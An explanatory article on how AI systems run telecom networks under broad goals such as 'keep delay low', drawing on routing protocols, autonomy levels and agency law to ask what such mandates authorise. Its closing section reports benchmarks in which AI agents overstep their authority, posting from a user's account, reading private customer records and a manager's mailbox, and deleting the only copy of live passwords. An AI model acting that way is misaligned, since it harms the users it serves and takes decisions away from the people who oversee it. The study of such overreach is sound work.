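# Scope and authorisation of autonomous action by AI systems under broad mandates

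## How AI systems come to run networks on general instructions

Telecommunications companies increasingly let software run parts of their networks, and often give it a goal instead of a list of steps. An AI system working towards a goal can make changes that no person asked for. Whether the company allowed such a change, and who answers for it, depends on how people worded the goal, which powers they gave the system and what checks they built in.

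In an invented but ordinary case, a company runs a network across Spain and France, and its engineers tell an AI system to keep delay low between Madrid and Paris. For months the traffic runs through Bordeaux. One evening the system predicts that the link from Bordeaux to Paris will fill up within the hour, and it moves the traffic to a longer path through Barcelona and Lyon. Nothing has failed, and no engineer mentioned Barcelona or Lyon. The company's staff find the change in the logs the next morning. The company is the *operator* here, meaning the organisation or person that runs the infrastructure and gives the system its instructions and powers.

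### How traffic finds its path

A network carries data in small packets. Machines called routers read the destination address on each packet and pass the packet to a neighbouring router. Packets do not normally carry their full route, so each router uses a table that lists the next step for each destination. Anyone who wants to reroute traffic has to change these tables.

Inside a single company's network, routers often build these tables with a protocol named OSPF (Open Shortest Path First). Engineers assign every link a number called its cost. The routers exchange information about their links until all of them hold the same map, and each then computes the route with the lowest total cost to every destination. Suppose each link in the example has a cost of 10. The route from Madrid to Paris has a total cost of 20 through Bordeaux and 30 through Barcelona and Lyon, so packets go through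 Bordeaux. If the system raises the cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link from 10 to 25 at both ends, the total through Bordeaux becomes 35, and the traffic moves to the route through Barcelona and Lyon.

That one number also moves packets from Madrid to places beyond Paris onto the Lyon path, including those of customers whom the instruction never covered. Packets that start in Bordeaux still take the direct link to Paris, because their detour through Madrid would cost 40. Standard OSPF adds up the link costs that engineers have entered and does not account for how busy a link is, so a person or program has to translate "low delay" into link costs.

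Routers use BGP (Border Gateway Protocol) to exchange routes between companies. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and which networks lie on the way. The neighbour chooses among these announcements by its operator's preferences first and by route length second. The preferences mostly follow contracts. An operator would rather send traffic through a customer that pays it than through a provider it must pay. If the system had moved the Madrid–Paris traffic onto another company's network, it would have changed the operator's bills and perhaps strained an agreement.

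Under OSPF and BGP, many separate machines choose the paths. A central controller is software that gathers the state of the whole network, computes paths in one place and sends the resulting settings to the routers. In *Intent-Based Networking*, Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues (2022) would ideally have the devices decide what to do among themselves, but they concede that this will often be impractical. Many devices only forward packets, and the volume of data and the time lags make it hard for each device to keep a view of the whole network. A central controller solves that problem, but it also gives one program the power to reroute all the network's traffic.

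### The closed loop

An autonomous controller works in a cycle of four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. All four draw on a shared store of knowledge. IBM described this cycle in the early 2000s as part of a programme for computer systems that manage themselves under policies set by people.

On the evening in question, the system monitors the network by collecting the delay between the two cities and the load on every link. It analyses these figures by comparing them with the goal and using its forecasting model to project them forward. Delay is still fine, but the projection shows the Bordeaux–Paris link overflowing. The system then plans a response, which could be to raise a link cost, split the traffic over two paths, hand some of it to another carrier or wait. It chooses to raise the link cost and executes the plan by sending the new number to two routers. Then it measures again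 and can correct itself if delay has risen on the Lyon path. The shared knowledge includes the map of the network, the traffic history, the operator's policies and the forecasting model. A mistake in this knowledge, such as a link missing from the map, will affect every step.

This is a *closed loop*, a control cycle in which software measures, decides, acts and measures again without a person at each turn. A script that pushes out settings at midnight and never checks the result is open-loop automation, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use the term in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*. By their definition, a closed loop such as a thermostat's is not enough to make a system autonomous. The system must also use predictive or adaptive models to interpret feedback against explicit goals and limits, and act within bounds that somebody has authorised.

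Closed loops are old, and the recent change is mainly in how they plan. Zhang and colleagues list four ways a system can make decisions: fixed rules, optimisation over an explicit model, policies learned from data, and planners that weigh alternatives and reason about future states of the network. LF Networking, the Linux Foundation's networking arm, argues that loops built on fixed rules have reached their limit, because when a fault matches no rule, the loop stalls and a person has to step in. It proposes giving an AI agent a high-level objective, such as using radio capacity efficiently in a crowded area while keeping the service reliable, and letting the agent work out the sequence of actions. LF Networking promotes its own open-source projects for this purpose, so it has reason to be enthusiastic. But it also warns against unvalidated agents on critical infrastructure and thinks simpler,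 more predictable machine learning is better for many network tasks.

The main reason to let AI systems run networks on general instructions is scale. *6G* (2026) assumes a dense national network with 100,000 to a million radio cells and about a million configuration decisions a day. That number is an engineering illustration, not a measurement, but real events point the same way. During a winter storm in January 2026, T-Mobile's network reportedly made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected, too many for a control room to order one at a time. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* attributes the figure to the company's chief technology officer, John Saw.

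### Stating the outcome and leaving out the method

Engineers call a goal of this kind an *intent*, and the practice of running a network on such goals intent-based networking. Clemm and colleagues define intent as the operational goals and outcomes that people set for a network without specifying how to reach them. Their document reflects the consensus of an internet research group and is not an internet standard. In its examples, an instruction to keep traffic from one region out of a second region, unless that is its destination, counts as intent, but an instruction to set up a private connection from A to B over path P does not, because it names the path.

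In the Madrid–Paris case, the software has to turn "low" into a figure, say 25 milliseconds, then work out which paths are acceptable, choose one and set the link weights to match. The engineers made none of these choices. Clemm and colleagues allow for the system to ask people to clarify or refine what they want, but an operator has to build that in.

Several of their sample intents are much more detailed than "keep delay low". One is to maximise utilisation, even if delay and packet loss increase, unless service levels fall by 20% or more from their historical average. Another is to keep a customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment even if service suffers. These intents specify what the operator will give up and how far it will go. The Madrid–Paris instruction has no such terms, so the system has to estimate how much extra load on Lyon is acceptable to save a few milliseconds.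 Even the more detailed intents mostly limit results, so a system could respect the 20% threshold and still have no indication of whether it may change the operator's BGP preferences.

### Requests and mandates, access and authority

A *request* is an instruction to do one specific thing, such as moving tonight's traffic to the Lyon path. A *mandate* is a standing instruction that sets a goal and leaves the choice of actions to the system, such as "Keep delay low between Madrid and Paris." (A standing rule that sends an alert when a link passes 80% load is neither, since it leaves the system nothing to choose.) An engineer can check a request by looking at whether the action happened. Almost everything a system does under a mandate is something nobody requested, so the lack of a request doesn't show that an action was unauthorised. The engineer has to ask whether the operator had allowed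 actions of that kind.

Knowing what the system's login permits does not answer that question, because access differs from authority. *Access* is what a system's credentials and tools make technically possible, while *authority* is what the operator has allowed, expressly or by implication. Suppose the system's account can change any link cost in the network and also BGP preferences, because the operator has always managed both from the same account. The engineers very probably meant to let the system adjust link costs between the two cities, but it is much less clear that they meant to let it change BGP preferences to send the traffic through a carrier that charges for it.

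The *scope* of a system is the boundary of its authority, covering actions, targets, data and time. An *out-of-scope action* is any action beyond that boundary, whether or not it does harm. A BGP change can be out of scope even if it halves the delay, and a link-cost change that congests the Lyon path can be a bad decision within scope. Operators who judge only by results will miss that the BGP change was out of scope, and may wrongly say that the link-cost change was too.

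Some researchers now build the distinction into their designs. For Zhang and colleagues, autonomy is trustworthy when a system's power to draw conclusions is matched by its means of checking them and by its permission to act on them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) treats each degree of autonomy as a contract that lists the tools the system may use, the evidence it must produce, the gates its actions must pass and the records it must keep. For a closed loop, the contract allows tools that can change the network, but only for a narrow set of actions. This limits the system's access to roughly what it has authority to do, and the vague login in the Madrid–Paris case would not satisfy such a contract.

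### The autonomy levels

TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association with more than 800 members, grades networks from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much their software does unaided. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets out the scale by dividing the work into five tasks and recording whether people or systems perform each one.

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
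|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Shared | People | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Shared | People | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Shared | Shared | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Shared |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

At Level 1, software runs a repetitive sub-task that people configured beforehand. Level 2 adds closed-loop operation for certain equipment under certain conditions. At Level 3, the system senses changes in real time and adjusts itself within some parts of the network. Level 4 extends analysis and decision-making to more complicated settings that span several parts, and Level 5 covers every service throughout its life cycle. A later TM Forum report, hosted by Nokia, treats the step from Level 3 to Level 4 as the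 large one because machines go from helping people decide to making the decisions themselves.

The definition of Level 4 includes closed loops that act on predictions. The industry is therefore trying to build systems that can make *forecast-triggered changes*, which are changes a system makes before anything has gone wrong because its own model predicts a problem or a gain. The rerouting through Lyon would count as the system working properly.

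A system's level does not determine its scope, however. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) points out that frameworks of this type measure how the decision loop is divided between the system and a person. One Level 4 system might control two link costs, and another might control every router in the country. Boasman-Patel and colleagues address scope separately and briefly. They want operators to be clear about who has the right to decide on a policy, which conditions lead to which actions, and where the policy applies.

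### How far operators had got by late 2026

Announcements of Level 4 almost always concern one job in one part of a network. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) gives the example of NBN Co, which earned Australia's first Level 4 validation in June 2026 with the equipment maker Ericsson. The job is to handle a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. By Ericsson's account, an AI agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause and carries out a fix, with automatic *rollback* (restoring the earlier state) if needed, and no person intervenes in the standard flow of work. People still set the objective, and the claim that no person intervenes covers only the standard flow.

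Validations like this are accumulating. TM Forum awarded 35 certificates to 21 operator networks at one event in November 2025, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025). TM Forum's June 2026 update reported 40 validations for 17 operators, and TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reported more than 35 at the November 2026 event. The batches may overlap, so adding these figures could overstate the total.

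Surveys of whole companies give a more modest picture, and nearly all of them come from firms that sell automation or advice about it.

- In TM Forum's own survey, published in March 2026, 21% of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, against 19% a year earlier. It reached 125 people in 80 companies.
- A vendor survey, IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, written with TM Forum on 2025 data, put 6% of operators at Level 4 and the average at 1.9. Some 22% expected to reach Level 4 within three years.
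- A survey by the consultancy Accenture, which Fierce Network also reports, placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1.
- Another consultancy survey, Bain & Company's *Accelerating autonomous networks*, found 20% claiming Level 4 or 5, but only in selected parts of their networks.

Bain's figure is compatible with the others, because an operator can have one job at Level 4 and still be at Level 2 overall. Accenture's figure is harder to reconcile with IBM's average of 1.9. Differences of this size are not surprising, because companies mostly grade themselves and TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective. TM Forum puts most operators "between Levels 2 and 3", which seems a fair guess, though possibly too high.

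Some operators also do not want higher levels of autonomy in every part of their networks. IBM's report found that many parts of networks stop at Level 3 because gaps in data or regulation outweigh the extra return, and Roberto Kung of Orange told IBM's researchers that forcing Level 4 everywhere makes no sense.

Agents built on language models have mostly taken over the earlier steps of the loop. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes operators deploying them to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and aiming to have them act unaided in the longer term. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues survey, the model helps to interpret goals and draft changes while separate controllers carry them out, and broad closed-loop control by language models has yet to be demonstrated. NBN Co's agent goes further, but only within its one job. The research firm TeckNexus,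 which tracks 50 of the more advanced operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from the handling of exceptions.

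## How a general instruction is read as authority to act

The engineers who asked for low delay between Madrid and Paris never wrote that the system could raise the cost of the Bordeaux–Paris link. If the system had authority to raise it, that authority came from the instruction by inference, and the inference usually runs like this:

1. The operator wants low delay between Madrid and Paris.
2. Raising the link cost will probably keep delay low.
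3. So the operator would approve of raising it.
4. So the system has authority to raise it.

People reason this way about their employers every day, mostly without trouble. But taken at face value, the argument gives the system authority to take any action that lowers delay, which could include buying capacity from another carrier or slowing down other customers as well as changing a link cost.

### From the goal to the operator's approval

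The two premises are often true, but both are less certain than they seem. "Low delay" might mean a low average or a limit that holds for every customer, and the operator may no longer care about a goal someone entered two years ago. The claim that the change will keep delay low depends on the system's forecast, but a wrong forecast would not by itself put the change out of scope.

The inference that the operator would approve is much weaker, because it holds only if the change damages nothing the operator cares about more than delay. The operator also wants to keep its bills down, honour its agreements with neighbouring networks and perhaps leave the Lyon path free for maintenance that night, but the instruction includes none of these aims. A system that has information only about delay will predict approval for every change that lowers it, including changes the engineers would have stopped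 at once.

### Consent that nobody gave

Even if a system knows all the operator's aims and correctly predicts that the operator would approve an action, that doesn't mean the operator has approved it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay on John Rawls's theory of justice, that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose an owner would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. It would be unfair to force the owner to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because they would have agreed on Monday.

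In another of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One argues that they should throw the hand in because the other would have agreed to this beforehand. Dworkin thinks the imagined agreement adds nothing to the player's real argument, which is that throwing the hand in is fair. Similarly, "the operator would have approved" often amounts to "this would have been good for the operator". The system can give that to an engineer as a reason for making the change, but it doesn't give the system permission to make it.

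Dworkin made an exception for a doctor who gives an unconscious patient a transfusion that the patient would have accepted at the time. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, starts from similar cases and argues that real consent protects both people's ability to live by their deepest commitments and their final say over certain decisions, which he calls sovereignty. Imagined consent can sometimes protect the first but has no value for the second. If a father insists on having the salt and his daughter withholds it for his health, she has overridden a decision that was his to make. Enoch also discusses the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent anyone who borrowed it without asking.

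A company cares who has the final say, even though it has no deepest commitments in quite this sense. It may let network engineers set link costs but leave carrier contracts to other staff, partly so that those staff can refuse. If a system signs a contract without asking them, it takes the decision away from them, even if they would have signed it. Unlike the unconscious patient, the operator also usually has somebody on call whom the system can ask.

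Researchers who study AI agents have begun to treat unauthorised action as a problem separate from harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a woman who asks her agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent deletes a few promotional emails, which does her no harm, but she had only asked for suggestions. Their benchmark counts such out-of-scope actions as failures, and the agents they tested took them in 19.2% of runs. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an experiment with three permission designs, relies on the same distinction: "user preference is not task authorization". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

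### Why some authority has to be implied

If a system has only the authority that somebody spelled out, "keep delay low" permits nothing, since it names no action. No delegate, human or otherwise, can work on those terms. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text on American law, illustrates the problem with the question of whether a customer who wants brakes repaired has to authorise the half-inch socket. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, use the example of someone who tells an assistant to send a document by overnight mail and so leaves the choice of courier to the assistant.

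AI developers depend on the same principle. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says models in agentic settings are expected to fill in missing details while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Asking permission for everything also tends to make the permission meaningless. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of cookie banners, which led users to agree out of habit instead of giving informed consent.

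The reply is right, and it changes how the inference should be made. The engineers did authorise something when they gave the system its goal, and how much is a question of interpretation. Asking what the operator allowed when it gave the instruction is different from asking what it would say if asked now, even though the answers are often the same.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes this in its definition of a mandate, which has to be a record that the principal (the person the agent acts for) creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. A full record covers the goal, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. By that standard, a thermostat's setting is a minimal, partial mandate, and the Madrid–Paris instruction isn't much fuller.

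### Actual authority

Courts have long dealt with incomplete instructions through the law of agency, which governs relationships in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that summarises judge-made law, set out the main American rules in its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

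Under these rules, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if the agent reasonably believes, when acting, that the principal wants it. The belief has to accord with what the principal has said or done, so the agent's own insight into what would benefit the principal is not enough. This requirement distinguishes the test from the four-step inference, which it otherwise resembles.

Actual authority extends to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives. An agent who knows what the principal meant by an instruction must follow that meaning. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the instruction in context. In Open Casebook's example, a driver who takes a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf but not a games console.

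In a harder example from the casebook, a photographer lets his business manager endorse and deposit cheques, and she understands from him that she may not bind him in other ways. The back of a magazine's cheque states that endorsing it releases all claims against the magazine. The casebook leaves the question to its students. Under the rule as stated, she seems to have no authority to release the claims, even though her usual signature would do so. Changing a link cost can also have an effect beyond the routine task. Routers often choose between equally good outside routes by taking the nearest exit, so an ordinary change to an internal link cost can send traffic out through a different company's network.

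Limits on an instruction narrow the agent's discretion without removing it. Riedl and Desai suppose that a principal allows up to $100 for overnight mail and wants it delivered by 10 a.m. An assistant who picks a $95 courier over an unreliable $75 postal service has probably acted within their authority. One who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50.

Under these rules, an agent's actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal "no longer would assent". An agent who can tell that the principal would now object must therefore hold back, but merely guessing that the principal would be pleased gives the agent no added authority. This asymmetry seems sensible for AI systems too, at least where waiting does little harm.

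Authority can also arise without consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) mentions agency of necessity, which the law recognises in narrow circumstances, traditionally emergencies in which the agent can't reach the principal. A forecast of congestion within the hour would be unlikely to qualify if an engineer were on call.

### Apparent authority and ratification

A principal may be bound by an act outside the agent's actual authority, but this does not mean the agent had permission to do it. The doctrine of *apparent authority* protects third parties who reasonably believe that an agent has authority because of something the principal did. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes a man who used an email address at the company Recovery Express to buy scrap railcars, though he held no position there. His cheque for about $116,000 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost,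 because a company email address is too little evidence of what its holder may buy.

DeMott contrasts this with a 1917 case against Thomas Edison's recording company. The company had authorised its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised them unconditional pay, as was normal in the trade. The court held the company to the promise because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit. A carrier that receives an order from the operator's regular purchasing account seems closer to the singers' position than to the railcar seller's. If a human employee placed that order without authority, the operator might well have to pay, but that liability would not show that it had authorised the purchase.

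*Ratification* is approval after the event. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition: the principal affirms an earlier act, which gives it the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. DeMott's *Ratification* adds that open-ended approval is ineffective because the principal has to assent to specific conduct.

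The operator's staff found the rerouting in the logs the next morning. If they left it in place without objecting, they probably didn't ratify it, particularly if the logs didn't show whose traffic had moved. Keeping the benefit of an act can count as assent, but normally only when the principal knows the material facts.

DeMott compares the right to ratify to an option, since the principal can wait to see how an act turns out before deciding whether to approve it. An operator that keeps the changes that went well and disowns the rest is using that option, and learns little about where its system's scope ends. If a principal knew of similar acts in the past and did not object, however, that supports an agent's belief that such acts are allowed in future. Staff who read the logs every morning and never object may therefore be widening the mandate without meaning to. Their silence does not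 have this effect if they never open the logs, so a system should not treat its own unreversed changes as approvals.

### Why the rules fit software imperfectly

All of this law concerns people and organisations. An agent must be a legal person and must agree to the role. A computer program meets neither requirement, so DeMott classes it with typewriters and fax machines, as an instrument of whoever uses it. American legislation on electronic transactions uses the term "electronic agent", but its official commentary describes the program as a tool.

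When something goes wrong, principals who want to escape liability commonly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who left the job to pursue their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. On DeMott's account, the user of a malfunctioning program has no such defence, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction. Liability for an actual outage also depends on other rules, but saying "we never authorised that" is unlikely to help the operator much against claims by outsiders.

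The rules are more useful within the company, but they make two assumptions that don't hold for software. The first is that an agent can be judged by what a reasonable person in its position would understand, and a program is not a person with a position. A program may have access to the contracts database and never consult it, and it is unclear whether that counts as knowing what the contracts contain. The second is that agents face consequences. Riedl and Desai point out that human agents, unlike software, can face financial and even criminal penalties for misbehaving. Kolt (2026), a legal scholar, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents, whose decisions people can't interpret and which act at great speed and scale.

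An operator can still use the test as a design standard by asking whether a competent network engineer, given the same instruction and information, would take the instruction to cover the action.

### What fills the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use the economics of contracts to explain why an instruction to a machine has gaps. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one because people can't foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts couldn't verify some of the conditions. Parties also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to renegotiate. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

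Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same holds for a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, and that errors in it are routine and largely unavoidable. They illustrate this with an earlier example from AI safety research. A robot earns rewards for carrying boxes across a room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward covers only boxes, whereas a person whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk round it.

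The person's contract contains implied terms supplied by law and custom, while the robot has only its formula. The parties to the person's contract can risk leaving so much out because they know when they make it that someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and count that against taking it. They doubt that a fixed rule such as "disturb as little as possible" would be enough, because the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

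AI has changed a good deal since 2018. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and Riedl and Desai note that instruction training has made them better at inferring what a request leaves out. A current model would very probably know about the vase. It is less likely to know which neighbouring carrier the operator has promised not to overload, or who has to sign for extra capacity, because often only the company's files and employees hold that information. Knowing a norm also does not subject the model to a penalty for breaking it.

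Precise targets can make the omissions worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' work on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. Teachers paid by test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. Similarly, delay is easy to measure to the millisecond but customers' goodwill is not, so a system focused on reducing delay may do so in ways that damage goodwill.

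One response economists give to incomplete contracts is to settle in advance who decides cases the contract does not cover. An operator could do the same by naming the person who decides cases the mandate leaves open. When a system infers authority from the mandate's purpose, it gains the right to decide those cases without anyone having chosen to grant it.

### Three actions under one mandate

Suppose the system can lower delay between Madrid and Paris in three ways, and its login permits all of them. Its authority to use each one depends on how the operator reads the mandate.

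| Reading of "keep delay low" | Change a link cost | Buy capacity from another network | Slow low-priority customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only actions that the operator has named | No | No | No |
| What a competent engineer would take it to cover | Yes, within normal limits | No, unless the operator has set a budget | Only if it is normal practice and the customers' contracts allow it |
| Anything that serves the goal | Yes | Yes, at any price | Depends on how the operator measures delay |

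Changing a link cost is the equivalent of buying petrol. The strictest reading forbids even this, which makes the mandate useless. A competent engineer would take the instruction to cover the change if the new value was in the usual range and the Lyon path had spare capacity, but not if the change was sure to overload Lyon or move traffic onto another carrier. The broadest reading allows the system to set any link cost to any value, regardless of the effect on customers in Bordeaux.

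Buying capacity spends money and commits the operator to another company. A delivery driver whose van breaks down would not conclude that the job included permission to buy a new one, and an engineer in the system's place would phone somebody. This holds even if a purchase is arguably "necessary" once no internal path will do. But if the operator already has an arrangement with the carrier and a monthly spending limit, buying within that limit is much like choosing the $95 courier. The broadest reading has no such limit, because the goal doesn't mention price.

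Slowing low-priority customers may take only a single setting, so the system can treat it as routine, like changing a link cost. But the burden falls on people who didn't give the instruction. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent governs effects on such bystanders, and the operator's approval alone can't settle it. If the customers bought a cheap service on terms that allow slowing at busy times, they have agreed to it, and an engineer might reasonably treat it as ordinary traffic management. But if their contracts rule it out, the mandate can't authorise it, however broadly it is read, because the operator can't delegate a right it doesn't have.

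Even the broadest reading doesn't settle whether the system may slow those customers' traffic, because some of their packets also travel between Madrid and Paris. The engineers wrote "low" without specifying whether they meant average delay or a limit for each customer. If they meant average delay, the system may slow these customers whenever everyone else gains more overall. If they meant a limit for each customer, slowing them could violate the instruction.

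## How often AI agents exceed their authority

People can disagree about what a competent engineer would take a mandate to cover. Researchers who measure overstepping avoid this problem by writing tasks with a fairly clear boundary. They give an AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act) access to more than the task allows, and count the runs in which it oversteps. Four benchmarks of this kind came out in 2026, with rates ranging from almost zero to about two thirds of runs. None of them involves routing, and all of them include something that encourages the agent to overstep.

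### Out-of-scope actions in everyday tasks

Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its user had not authorised. They turned each case into an "authorization contract" with three parts: the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the task's scope. In one task, the user wants the agent to find the cause of a compilation error and lets it consult a forum, but has not allowed it to post there. An agent that posts a reply from the user's account and then reports the right fix has completed the task but exceeded its scope. The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure.

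Each of the 286 tasks was run with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three agent products (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results), for a total of 6,864 runs. Nothing in the test environment blocked the out-of-scope action, but the agent could always finish the task without it, and a simulated user replied if the agent asked a question.

Agents went out of scope in 19.2% of runs overall, but the rate varied widely. In OpenAI's agent kit, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort went out of scope in 10.5% of its runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. Of the 6,327 runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained an out-of-scope action, almost the same as the overall rate. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and product, the completion rate was unrelated to the rate of overstepping.

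Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. The out-of-scope rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, agents took the harmful action in 17.9% of runs and the harmless one in 20.8%, a gap that could be chance. Surprisingly, in a comparison of 87 pairs, agents overstepped less often when the environment contained a malicious instruction (17.6% of runs) than when it contained only ordinary pressures (23.5%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to respect the limits of what a user has authorised. That would fit these results, though the experiment doesn't test it.

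Agents went out of scope in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The difference remains after adjustment for model, product, effort and type of task, but it is only an association. The agents chose when to ask, and the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways, so these figures don't measure how much an operator would gain by requiring agents to ask.

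The benchmark counts only the actions on each task's list, so it misses any overstepping that the researchers did not foresee. Another language model judged the runs, and a human checker agreed with it on 97 of 100. The tasks were also limited to five minutes, whereas a routing system may work under the same mandate for months.

### Tempting shortcuts

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. It defines an agent's boundary as the data it may access, the tools it may use, the task it may pursue and the period over which it may act. A run counts as "drift" if any action crosses any part of this boundary without an attacker prompting it.

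Each of the 648 test cases offers a sufficient but laborious way to do the job and several unauthorised shortcuts. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs. An agent that drifts beyond its authority also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to enrich the draft. The results of the permitted steps contain details that make the next, unauthorised step look natural, but never an instruction to take it.

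Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. The six that completed more than 90% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its tasks, but it completed them without drifting in only 40% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in just 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks, and an agent has fewer chances to overstep when it does less.

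The models could usually have avoided drifting. For 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run by one of eight models finished the job with no violation. Drift also tended to recur when a model repeated a task. The three models with the highest rates drifted in roughly 85% of their attempts at tasks on which they drifted at least once.

Most of the drift consisted of reading too much data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crossed the data boundary in 45% of runs, but the tool, task and time boundaries in only 13% to 15% each. This difference is important to a network operator because a system that reads customer records it doesn't need has exceeded its scope and may have broken privacy law, but it hasn't rerouted any traffic.

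The finding that more capable models drift more deserves some caution. AuthorizationBench found no such link, and within the Qwen family the largest model drifted least. The boundary in the drift benchmark also depends partly on unwritten professional norms, about which careful people may disagree. A person who checked 20 of the cases judged the permitted route workable in only 14, so in some tasks an agent may have had little choice but to cross the boundary.

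### The effect of a stated boundary

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a third benchmark, which tests how much depends on telling the agent where the boundary lies. The paper calls an action overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place the researchers had marked as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a directory containing two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the company's live passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the passwords.

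Researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a paragraph setting out the scope of the user's consent. They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with three different models. Removing the paragraph raised the overeager rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

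Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmark designers, because an agent told the boundary explicitly no longer needs to infer it. Operators could take it as good news, since it suggests that agents mostly respect written limits. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the result as an upper bound. In their full set of 500 scenarios, which varied four other features at the same time, making the boundary explicit changed GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. When they repeated the MiniMax test without the paragraph, using a different random seed, the rate was 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

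The differences between agent products were larger. In the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, an open-source product that by default stops and asks whether to continue. The model was the same in both products, so the difference came from the software around it. OpenHands stayed below 5% with every model tested and completed about as many tasks as the other products, although the researchers left out runs that timed out.

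Fixed rules determined which runs counted as overeager. A person checked 50 runs and found no overeager ones that the rules had missed, but judged about a quarter of those the rules had flagged to be false alarms, all in one type of scenario. The published rates are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Why the rates differ

The three experiments set different traps and count different things.

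| Benchmark by | What counts as out of scope | What tempts the agent | Share of runs out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Actions on a list for each task | Pressures modelled on real cases | 10.5% to 26.6%, by model, effort and product |
| Cao and colleagues | Marked shortcuts, including needless reading | Details that make a shortcut look useful | 43% to 61% for the six models that completed more than 90% of tasks |
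| Qu and colleagues | Unauthorised changes, and reading from sensitive places | Files and settings within reach that the user never mentioned | 0.2% to 27.7%, by model and product |

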